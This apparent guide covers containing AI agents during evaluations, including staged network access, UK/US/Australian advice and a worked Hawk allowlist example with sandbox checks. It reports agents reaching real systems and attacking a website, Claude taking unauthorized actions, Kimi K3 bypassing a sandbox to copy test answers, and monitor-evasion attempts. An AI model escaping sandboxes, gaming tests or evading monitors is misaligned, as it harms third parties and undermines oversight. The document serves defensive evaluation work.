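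If the agent still seems to fail because it lacks something outside the sandbox, the next stage is to allow the few hosts that provide it, through a proxy that limits and records requests. The evaluator can run the same tasks with and without those hosts to see what the access adds. In a hacking exercise, the agent should attack only machines that the evaluator owns or has permission to test, and should not attack hosts that are allowed only because they supply documentation.

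The last option is supervised live access, for questions such as whether an agent can cope with websites as they change. Somebody has to watch the run and be able to stop it. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have helped expose its open connection sooner. In its August update, Anthropic describes a classifier that now monitors some of its training environments and is designed to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. Automatic blocking matters because an agent can take hundreds of steps in a run, and a person may not understand a harmful step until it is over.

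A developer with a release date may not have time to reach the last of these stages. In that case, it should describe a low score as what the agent achieved offline and leave a margin for what internet access might add. The developer in the earlier example could have required stronger safeguards for any model that completed 35% or more of the exercises offline, which would have included the model that scored 40%.

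## What do evaluators and governments now require?

Between August and November 2026, public bodies in the UK, the US and Australia published advice on containing agents during tests, after agents in several tests had reached real systems. These bodies all want tighter limits on what an agent can reach, but almost none of the advice is compulsory. The firmest rules are the ones evaluators have set for their own tests.

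### Who is asking, and with what force

After the July incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, AISI says it has made all three changes and can resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work.

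These changes apply only to AISI's own tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), a paper on the practices that developers of advanced models most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) calls the paper technical guidance. AISI says in the paper that it does not seek to mandate requirements, though the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards.

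On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. CAISI, a part of NIST that was evidently renamed for the same reason, led the work.

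The Australian Signals Directorate, whose Australian Cyber Security Centre advises the public and businesses, followed with *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The document is for organisations that test what AI models can do in cyber security.

Scientists went further in an open letter of October 2026, calling on organisations to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet, at least at first. The Greek technology news site Infocom reports that the letter has 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no legal force.

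The table compares these positions with the rules on Hawk, METR's evaluation platform.

| Source | Starting setting | Who decides | What to monitor or record | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | No internet access unless someone justifies it | AISI, for its own tests | The agent's actions during the run | AISI's evaluations |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | A strict allowlist | Senior leaders, before a run starts or resumes | Traffic through a gateway, and signs of unintended access | Highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards |
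| Australian Signals Directorate | Depends on an analysis of how the agent could misuse its access | Senior leaders who authorise tests | Unexpected or unauthorised activity | Higher-risk cyber security tests |
| Open letter | Disconnected | Each organisation, ideally under international standards | Failures of containment | Models that can find and exploit software flaws |
| METR's Hawk | No internet access | The task's author or the person running the test, depending on the level | Requests that pass through the proxy | Every task on the platform |

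### No connection, or a few permitted hosts

In the August report in which it ended default internet access in its own tests, AISI also said evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it could go. AISI had previously thought a model's alignment training might make explicit rules about the internet unnecessary. It now argues that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

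The US agencies start from least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task needs. According to The Vanguard USA, they ask operators to limit network access with a strict allowlist and to send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The allowlist can be empty, so this advice is compatible with AISI's. A task that needs nothing from outside, like the date-sorting exercise, should get no connection under either set of advice.

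The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. This would help prevent an agent from finding what earlier agents left on a shared machine, which a network block doesn't prevent. They ask operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unmonitored. An evaluator who puts a complete agent program in the sandbox has to give it a route to a model, and needs to monitor that route as well.

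The scientists who signed the letter want organisations to start with an air gap, which Infocom explains as disconnection from the internet. They accept that some models will stay connected, but say those models' permissions should reflect how hard it is to predict whether a model's behaviour will lead to a security failure.

If only the sandbox has to be offline, many evaluators already comply with the letter. If the model itself has to be offline, a developer could comply by running it on an isolated network, but an outside evaluator who calls the model over the internet could not.

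The letter and the US practices differ most when a task needs one outside site. The US agencies would let the agent reach it through the gateway, while the signatories would prefer to start without that access. OpenAI's July incident supports the signatories' preference, because its agents reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use. However, an air gap would rule out tests that depend on live websites.

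### Who may open the connection

AISI's August report requires a justification for internet access but doesn't specify who must accept it. In its October account, AISI says it has also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

The US agencies say organisations should start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. They also recommend that independent auditors assess the controls, so leaders wouldn't have to rely entirely on the team that wants to run the test. The Australian guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise this kind of testing, such as chief information security officers.

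Approval by senior leaders makes somebody accountable, but it may not catch a particular open connection. An executive who approves 200 tasks is unlikely to read each task's files, and on Hawk's `standard` level one line in one of those files can allow access to the whole internet. The person running the test still has to approve the hosts for each task, within limits the leaders set.

No approval rule would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because nobody knew the connection was open. Finding that kind of mistake requires testing the controls.

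### Testing the controls before a restart

The US practices are the most specific about checking that controls work. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logging, egress allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other layers of containment all work. The agencies also want operators to test their controls before first use by having both people and AI systems try to defeat them. Operators should use AI systems for this only if an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, since an agent trying to get out of a sandbox might succeed.

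The agencies also say operators should have a policy for shutting agents down that covers unintended activity, monitor outages and tampering. An evaluator following this advice would stop a run when its monitor failed, even if the agent seemed to be behaving normally. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns, make sure operators can isolate systems, and use short-lived credentials that are quick to revoke.

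Developers have begun to do some of this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of these environments had restarted by the start of September, but some were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools.

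During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stronger protection than a log that somebody reads the next day, but it is still a second line of defence because a classifier can miss things. It helps with tests run by outside companies only if they use it too.

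Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tooling. That result is reassuring about the tooling but is little evidence about the four incidents, since Anthropic traced them all to tests that the same outside partner had built.

OpenAI tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. This resembles the US advice that operators should try to defeat their own monitors.

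### What the records should show

AISI and the US agencies both want tests to be monitored while they run. The US agencies suggest canaries, which are decoys that an agent has no reason to touch. For example, an operator could place a false password on a machine that the agent shouldn't be able to reach, and any attempt to use the password would show that the agent had reached the machine. Canaries work only if the operator has defined the agent's boundaries beforehand, which the agencies also recommend.

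A log of individual requests, like the one Hawk's proxy keeps, shows what an agent did, but an investigator also needs to know how the test was set up.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI security tests, asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell which runs it affected. It argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", similar to a record of software changes, showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed.

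This is a good idea, and a reliable receipt could have narrowed Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs. But the receipt should include the result of a connection test, because one that recorded only the intended settings would have listed "no internet access" for the runs in which the agents had it.

After an incident, the US agencies want operators to preserve the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. This may conflict with single-use infrastructure if the evaluator deletes each sandbox as soon as a run ends. One solution is to keep a copy of any sandbox that triggered an alert.

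### What counts as an incident

The US agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies can be explicit or implicit, and must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action.

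AISI's July case seems to meet this definition. The prompt contained no rules for the open internet, but an agent that deceives strangers has clearly gone beyond what its operator intended. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent thought it was in a simulation. An agent that follows a planted instruction to leak data would not meet the definition, although an allowlist helps against both problems.

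The open letter proposes an international body that would set standards for alignment and containment. Organisations would report containment failures to the body, which would track them and later make them public. AISI's case fits this proposal less well, because no agent broke out of its virtual machine. A reporting system limited to broken barriers could miss harm done through a connection left open on purpose.

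The US agencies ask organisations to share details of incidents and near misses as early as feasible with NIST and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate. Near misses are worth reporting because AISI's July tests produced several.

### All agents, or only high-risk tests?

Suppose an evaluator gives the date-sorting task to a model that is also good at hacking. The Australian guidance covers agents that can run code, but it wouldn't apply here because it is about assessing cyber capabilities and preparing agents for cyber defence. The US practices might apply because they are for highly capable agents, but their main concern is unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The letter would apply whatever the task, because its recommendation depends on what the model can do. On Hawk, the sandbox would start offline regardless of the model or the task.

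A model's capabilities are a better criterion than the subject of a test for deciding when the strictest rules apply, because a capable model can use an open connection in any task. Evaluators also don't know all of a new model's capabilities before they test it. Limiting the strictest rules to high-risk tests does save effort, and the worst known incidents came from hacking exercises.

These documents are mainly meant to protect outsiders and keep people in control, so they are a poor guide to protecting evaluation scores. An agent that copies a published bug fix may harm no one and still invalidate the result. According to Infocom, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's restrictions and copied test answers from GitHub. Evaluators therefore have a reason to block internet access in ordinary coding tests even when no security guidance calls for it.

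### Recorded data and provider-executed tools

AISI's August report and the accounts of the US practices by The Vanguard USA and ExecutiveGov do not mention recorded data or provider-executed tools, both of which matter to anyone trying to follow the advice.

A strict allowlist doesn't block provider-executed search, which runs on the model provider's servers. The US advice to give an agent only the tools it needs would be a reason to turn this search off, but an evaluator who read only the part about networks could miss that advice. A developer testing its own model can also restrict the servers that run the search, which an outside evaluator can't do. The letter's call to disconnect the model more plainly rules out this search, because a model that can search the web is not disconnected. METR's advice to treat these tools as network access is clearer still.

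Recorded data would make the letter's proposal easier to follow, since a test could use saved web pages or responses without a connection. AISI already recommends using static copies of websites, but to make scores repeatable, not for security. For a task that only reads data, a recording would often be safer than a permitted host. An evaluator asked to justify a connection should first explain why a recording wouldn't work.

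### What may become compulsory

The laws now under discussion mostly concern reporting. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from AI-powered threats and from losing control of AI systems. He said the measures would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The magazine notes that the success of a mandatory scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined a "frontier" model.

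In the US, some organisations already must report cyber security incidents to CISA, and the voluntary practices include a reminder to meet such duties. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

A duty to report incidents could encourage evaluators to close connections they don't need, because each incident would have legal consequences. It would help less with connections that nobody knows are open. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a 72-hour deadline that began on discovery would have started about seven months after the agent entered somebody else's machine.

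## How does an evaluator set and check the network policy for one task?

Suppose an agent has to repair a Python program that converts a company's invoices into euros. The program fetches exchange rates from a web service at `rates.example.org`, an invented address. The service gives the number of dollars per euro, and the program multiplies by that number when it should divide. At a rate of 1.25, it turns a $500 invoice into €625 instead of €400.

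### Listing what the task needs

The evaluator first lists everything that the agent, the program and the tests would normally get over a network, then looks for a way to supply each item without giving the sandbox network access.

| Need | Usual source | How the evaluator supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls | The model provider's servers | The harness makes them from outside the sandbox |
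| The program's repository | A code-hosting site | A copy in the image, without the fix or any later history |
| Two packages: `requests`, which fetches web pages, and `pytest`, which runs tests | PyPI | Fixed versions installed in the image |
| Documentation | The packages' websites and the rate service's website | Saved pages that match the installed versions |
| Exchange rates | `rates.example.org` | A second container that replays recorded responses |

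The rates take the most work. The program reads the service's address from a settings file, so the evaluator can point the program at the second container. The recording has to cover every date in the visible and hidden tests, including a Saturday, when the service publishes nothing and the program should use Friday's rate. It should also cover a few dates that an agent might try on its own.

On Hawk, the network policy for this version is one line, `isolation: strict`. The two containers can reach each other but not the internet.

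### Checking that the task can be solved

Before testing any agent, the evaluator applies a known correct repair in the closed sandbox and runs the hidden tests, which should pass. The same tests should fail on the broken program. Running them on a developer's laptop isn't enough, because its internet connection may hide a missing file.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a similar check for a benchmark in which agents rebuild 250 applications and websites, with a running copy of each original to use. Every hidden test must first pass on the original, and human reviewers then inspect it, so an agent is unlikely to fail because a test is impossible to pass.

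Running a known solution doesn't reveal every gap, because it doesn't require looking anything up. If the saved documentation lacks the page that explains which way round the rates are, the repair still passes. A trial run with an agent is more likely to expose the missing page. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports two such runs, made to find faults in the set-up that would have spoiled the real attempt, in which an agent was asked to submit an app to Apple's App Store.

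### Opening the live registry

Now suppose the agent must also upgrade the program to whichever release of `requests` is newest on the day of the run. The agent can't find out which release that is from a frozen mirror, so the sandbox needs access to PyPI. The exchange rates can still come from recorded data.

An allowlist with PyPI's two download hosts would work, but it would let the agent install almost any public package. The task needs only `requests` and the four packages it depends on, so the evaluator can write something narrower:

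```yaml
isolation:
  level: strict
  allow_domains: [files.pythonhosted.org]
  allow_requests:
    - host: pypi.org
      methods: [GET]
      paths:
        - "/simple/requests/"
        - "/simple/certifi/"
        - "/simple/charset-normalizer/"
        - "/simple/idna/"
        - "/simple/urllib3/"
```

The agent can open only these five index pages. The file host doesn't organize addresses by package name, so the evaluator can't narrow that entry in the same way. But pip gets each file's address from an index page, so the agent can't easily download other packages unless it already has their files' addresses.

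This list breaks more easily than the two-host version. If the newest release of `requests` has a fifth dependency, the install fails until somebody adds a path for it. The evaluator should therefore rerun the known solution on the day of the test, since a new release might also have broken the solution itself.

Request rules are also safer when Hawk's egress proxy is off. A plain list of hosts would then permit uploads as well as downloads, but a run with `allow_requests` rules won't start, according to METR.

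Opening the registry can also break access to the recorded rates. Programs in the sandbox then send their web requests to the proxy, except requests to neighbouring containers that declare a port or a DNS record. If the rates container declares neither, requests for the rates also go to the proxy, which has no rule for them.

### Five checks before the agent starts

Hawk starts a `strict` run only if it can apply all of that level's controls. For example, it rejects a task that sets its own DNS server. METR advises launching one small run first and says that if this run starts, every `strict` control is in place.

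That is useful, but it doesn't show that the evaluator wrote the right list. METR also says that Hawk does not yet automatically probe the sandbox or validate the configuration before a cyber evaluation, and tells evaluators to read back the settings Hawk generated. When the proxy is used, the usual list of permitted domains is empty and the hosts appear in a separate policy, so an evaluator who checked only the usual list might think the sandbox was closed.

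The evaluator therefore has to test the connection as well as read the settings. For the live version of the invoice task, five checks cover the main risks:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request a page from an unrelated host | The proxy refuses it | The list is too broad, or nothing enforces it |
| Connect to that host's numerical address without using the proxy | The connection fails | There is a way around the proxy |
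| Open the `requests` index page and install the package | Both work | A host or path is missing |
| Send a few bytes of dummy text to `pypi.org` as an upload | The proxy refuses it | The proxy is off, or a rule permits too many methods |
| Make a model request that includes the provider's web search | An error says the tool is not supported | The restriction on provider tools is off or doesn't cover this run |

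The unrelated host has to be working, since a connection to a broken host would fail even if the policy allowed it. A server that the evaluator owns is a good choice, because the evaluator can check its records to confirm that no request arrived.

The test upload should contain no real package or login details, so that it publishes nothing if the proxy fails to block it. PyPI would reject such an upload anyway, so an error message alone doesn't show that the proxy blocked it. The evaluator has to find the refusal in the proxy's log.

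The sandbox can't call the model, so the evaluator checks search through the harness by running one throwaway sample with web search turned on. If Hawk's restriction works, the sample ends with the error "tool 'web_search' is not supported". The real run should then leave search out of its requests.

For the closed version, the evaluator runs the same unrelated-host and search checks, but confirms that the recorded rate service works instead of PyPI. There is no outside host to upload to.

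### Testing from the agent's own account

A check is reliable only if it runs under the same conditions as the agent. On its Ubuntu machines, *RECREATIONWORLD* blocks traffic according to the user account that sends it. If the rule names an account called `agent`, but a mistake in the harness starts the agent as `worker`, a check run as `agent` will fail to connect, as expected, even though the actual agent can reach the whole internet.

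The benchmark's designers avoid this by running their checks under the same identity or access token the agent will use. The checks also confirm that the agent can write to its own folder but can't read the protected files. The designers acknowledge that an agent that gained another account's privileges could still get past the Ubuntu filter. Their macOS and Windows firewalls cover the whole machine.

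Hawk's network rules don't depend on the user account, but the evaluator should still run the first four checks from the agent's container, with the network settings that the agent's programs will receive. Testing from the harness wouldn't show what the sandbox can reach, because the harness has open internet access. The search check has to use the run's own model credentials, because Hawk restricts provider tools only for certain credentials.

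### Why a failed check should stop the run

If the unrelated host responds, the evaluator no longer knows what the agent can reach. Continuing the run after noting the fault is risky even for a task as harmless as repairing an invoice program. The score may reflect copied work, and stopping the run later can't undo anything the agent has done to somebody else's system.

In *RECREATIONWORLD*, a failed isolation check invalidates the run instead of lowering the model's score, which is fairer because the fault is the evaluator's. On Windows, the software checks that the firewall rules are active, that the model is reachable and, if a suitable test host is available, that direct access to that host fails. If any check fails, the run ends before the agent starts. The software restores the original firewall settings afterwards, and invalidates the run if it can't.

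These checks show only the state of the network when they run. A setting could change during an attempt, which the benchmark allows to last up to 20 hours. For a long test, the evaluator should check the unrelated host again during the run and at the end, and discard the result if the host has become reachable.

The five checks above take little time compared with a run of several hours, so the evaluator can do them before every run, not only when restarting after an incident.

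An evaluator should repeat invalid runs instead of dropping them. If one model's runs fail the checks more often on hard tasks, leaving those runs out would raise its average score.

### Names that can't belong to anyone

The customers on this task's invoices need email addresses and websites. If the evaluator makes up ordinary-looking ones, some may belong to real companies, as happened with the fictional company in Irregular's hacking exercise.

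The organisations that manage internet names have reserved some for this purpose, so nobody can register a name ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`, or the domains `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org`. METR uses `target.example.com` when it shows how to permit access to a practice target. For a hacking exercise, `.test` is safer because `example.com` leads to a real web page. Some IP addresses are also reserved for documentation, including 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255.

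A reserved domain only ensures that a fictional company's web address doesn't belong to a real one. Agents have also found real companies by searching for a fictional company's name, so the evaluator should look up the name before the test and again whenever they reuse it.

These names make a test look less realistic, since a company whose website ends in `.test` is obviously invented, though realism hardly matters in the invoice task. An evaluator who needs a convincing address can register an ordinary domain and keep paying for it as long as anyone uses the test.

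### Telling the agent the truth about its access

The prompt should match the access that the evaluator has checked. For the live version, it might include:

> You may install `requests` and its dependencies from PyPI. The sandbox also contains a copy of the exchange-rate service with recorded data. You do not have permission to use any other outside system. If you find that you can reach one, assume it is real, leave it alone and mention it in your final answer. If you can't finish the task, use the `stop` tool and explain why.

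This prompt describes what the agent is allowed to do, which remains true even if a control fails. The statement "You have no internet access" would then become false, and it would give the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In the runs that reached real companies, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. According to SC Media, the OpenAI model that attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests had been told the same thing.

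The sentence about other systems is worth including because AISI saw far fewer severe attacks in simulated tests after researchers added a similar sentence. The evaluator should also test the `stop` tool in a trial run, since the agent in Anthropic's January incident tried to leave and couldn't.

Telling the agent that the rates are recorded does no harm here, and it may save the agent from investigating why the service has no data for some dates. An evaluator testing how an agent behaves when it believes its actions are real might leave this information out, but should keep the statements about permission.

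### What the agent can learn from a closed sandbox

The agent may still realise it is in a test without that sentence. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes what OpenClaw found out when its sandbox could initially reach only the relays for model calls. The researchers had asked it to discover how and why they had deployed it.

The agent identified AISI by name, recognised the cloud provider, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the sandbox's settings. A single request returned the names of over a thousand models AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes), and the agent used them to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

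AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover, but not how often one would do so while repairing an invoice program. An evaluator can still easily remove some of these clues, for example by giving accounts and machines neutral names. In the invoice task, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need to contain a list of models that the agent could read.

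AISI points out that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test, so removing everything isn't a complete solution. AISI is also concerned that an agent may include what it has learned in requests to outside services, which is another reason to keep the allowlist short.

### Reading the logs and transcripts

After the run, the evaluator compares the proxy's log with what the task should have needed. An invented extract for the live version might contain these requests:

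| Request | Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GET `pypi.org/simple/requests/` | Allowed | The agent is installing the package |
| GET `pypi.org/simple/pip/` | Refused | pip is looking for a newer version of itself |
| GET `pypi.org/simple/eurotools/` | Refused | The agent is trying another library |
| POST `pypi.org/` | Refused | The agent, or a program it ran, tried to send data |

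The second request is harmless, and the third may be a sensible attempt to find a ready-made converter. The evaluator can explain the fourth only by reading the transcript. The evaluator's own upload check will produce a similar entry, so it helps to note when the checks ran. The rate service should also log which requests had no recorded response.

Some problems appear only in the transcript, such as an agent finding the fix in a file the evaluator forgot to remove. Others may appear first in the network traffic, as in AISI's July incident.

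If there are 200 runs, few evaluators will read every transcript in full. They could read all those with an unexplained request and a random sample of the rest. A small sample can miss a lot, though. If 9.5% of the runs had a problem, the chance of finding none in 30 random transcripts would be:

0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

A problem that doesn't appear in 30 transcripts could still occur in nearly one run in ten. Software can help evaluators read more transcripts. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

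### What a paper should report

Readers need to know what the agents could reach, even if it is unflattering. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember information from earlier sessions. Singh kept the hidden tests and reference solutions out of the agents' containers, but reports that "the run is not network-isolated".

The missing network block probably did little damage to the scores, because the tasks depend on random markers that appear only in the earlier sessions and an agent couldn't find them on the web. Readers can judge this only because Singh describes both the tasks and the missing block. From his description, anyone who reuses the benchmark with a more capable model can also see that they need to add one.

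For the invoice task, a few sentences would be enough (the numbers are invented):

> Agents could reach only PyPI's index pages for `requests` and its four dependencies, and PyPI's file host. A proxy outside the sandbox enforced this limit and refused uploads. We turned off provider-executed tools. We tested the connection from the agent's account before each of 200 runs and repeated the three runs that failed this test. We recorded the exchange rates on 14 September 2026, and all runs took place on 2 October 2026.

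The date matters because the newest release of `requests` may be different a week later. The paper should also include the prompt's wording about access and describe any problems found in the logs or transcripts.

If the controls differ between tasks, readers need separate scores. On Android, *RECREATIONWORLD* relies on measures such as offline build files and does not yet confirm that a network filter is in place. Its designers say that these measures don't amount to hard network isolation. Because they publish a score for each platform, a reader can leave Android out and recalculate the averages:

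| Model | All five platforms | Without Android |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.8% | 32.3% |

The top three stay in the same order, but Grok 4.6 falls just behind Qwen3.8-Max, so its lead over Qwen3.8-Max depends on the platform with the weakest network controls. This isn't evidence that any agent copied from the internet, since the Android tasks may have been easier.

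The evaluator should keep a more detailed record than the paper has room for. SC Media suggests recording the harness version, the network policy actually in effect, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, the date, and a reference to the stored evidence for each run. If someone later discovers that one version of the harness left the connection open, the evaluator can identify the affected runs and correct the published results.
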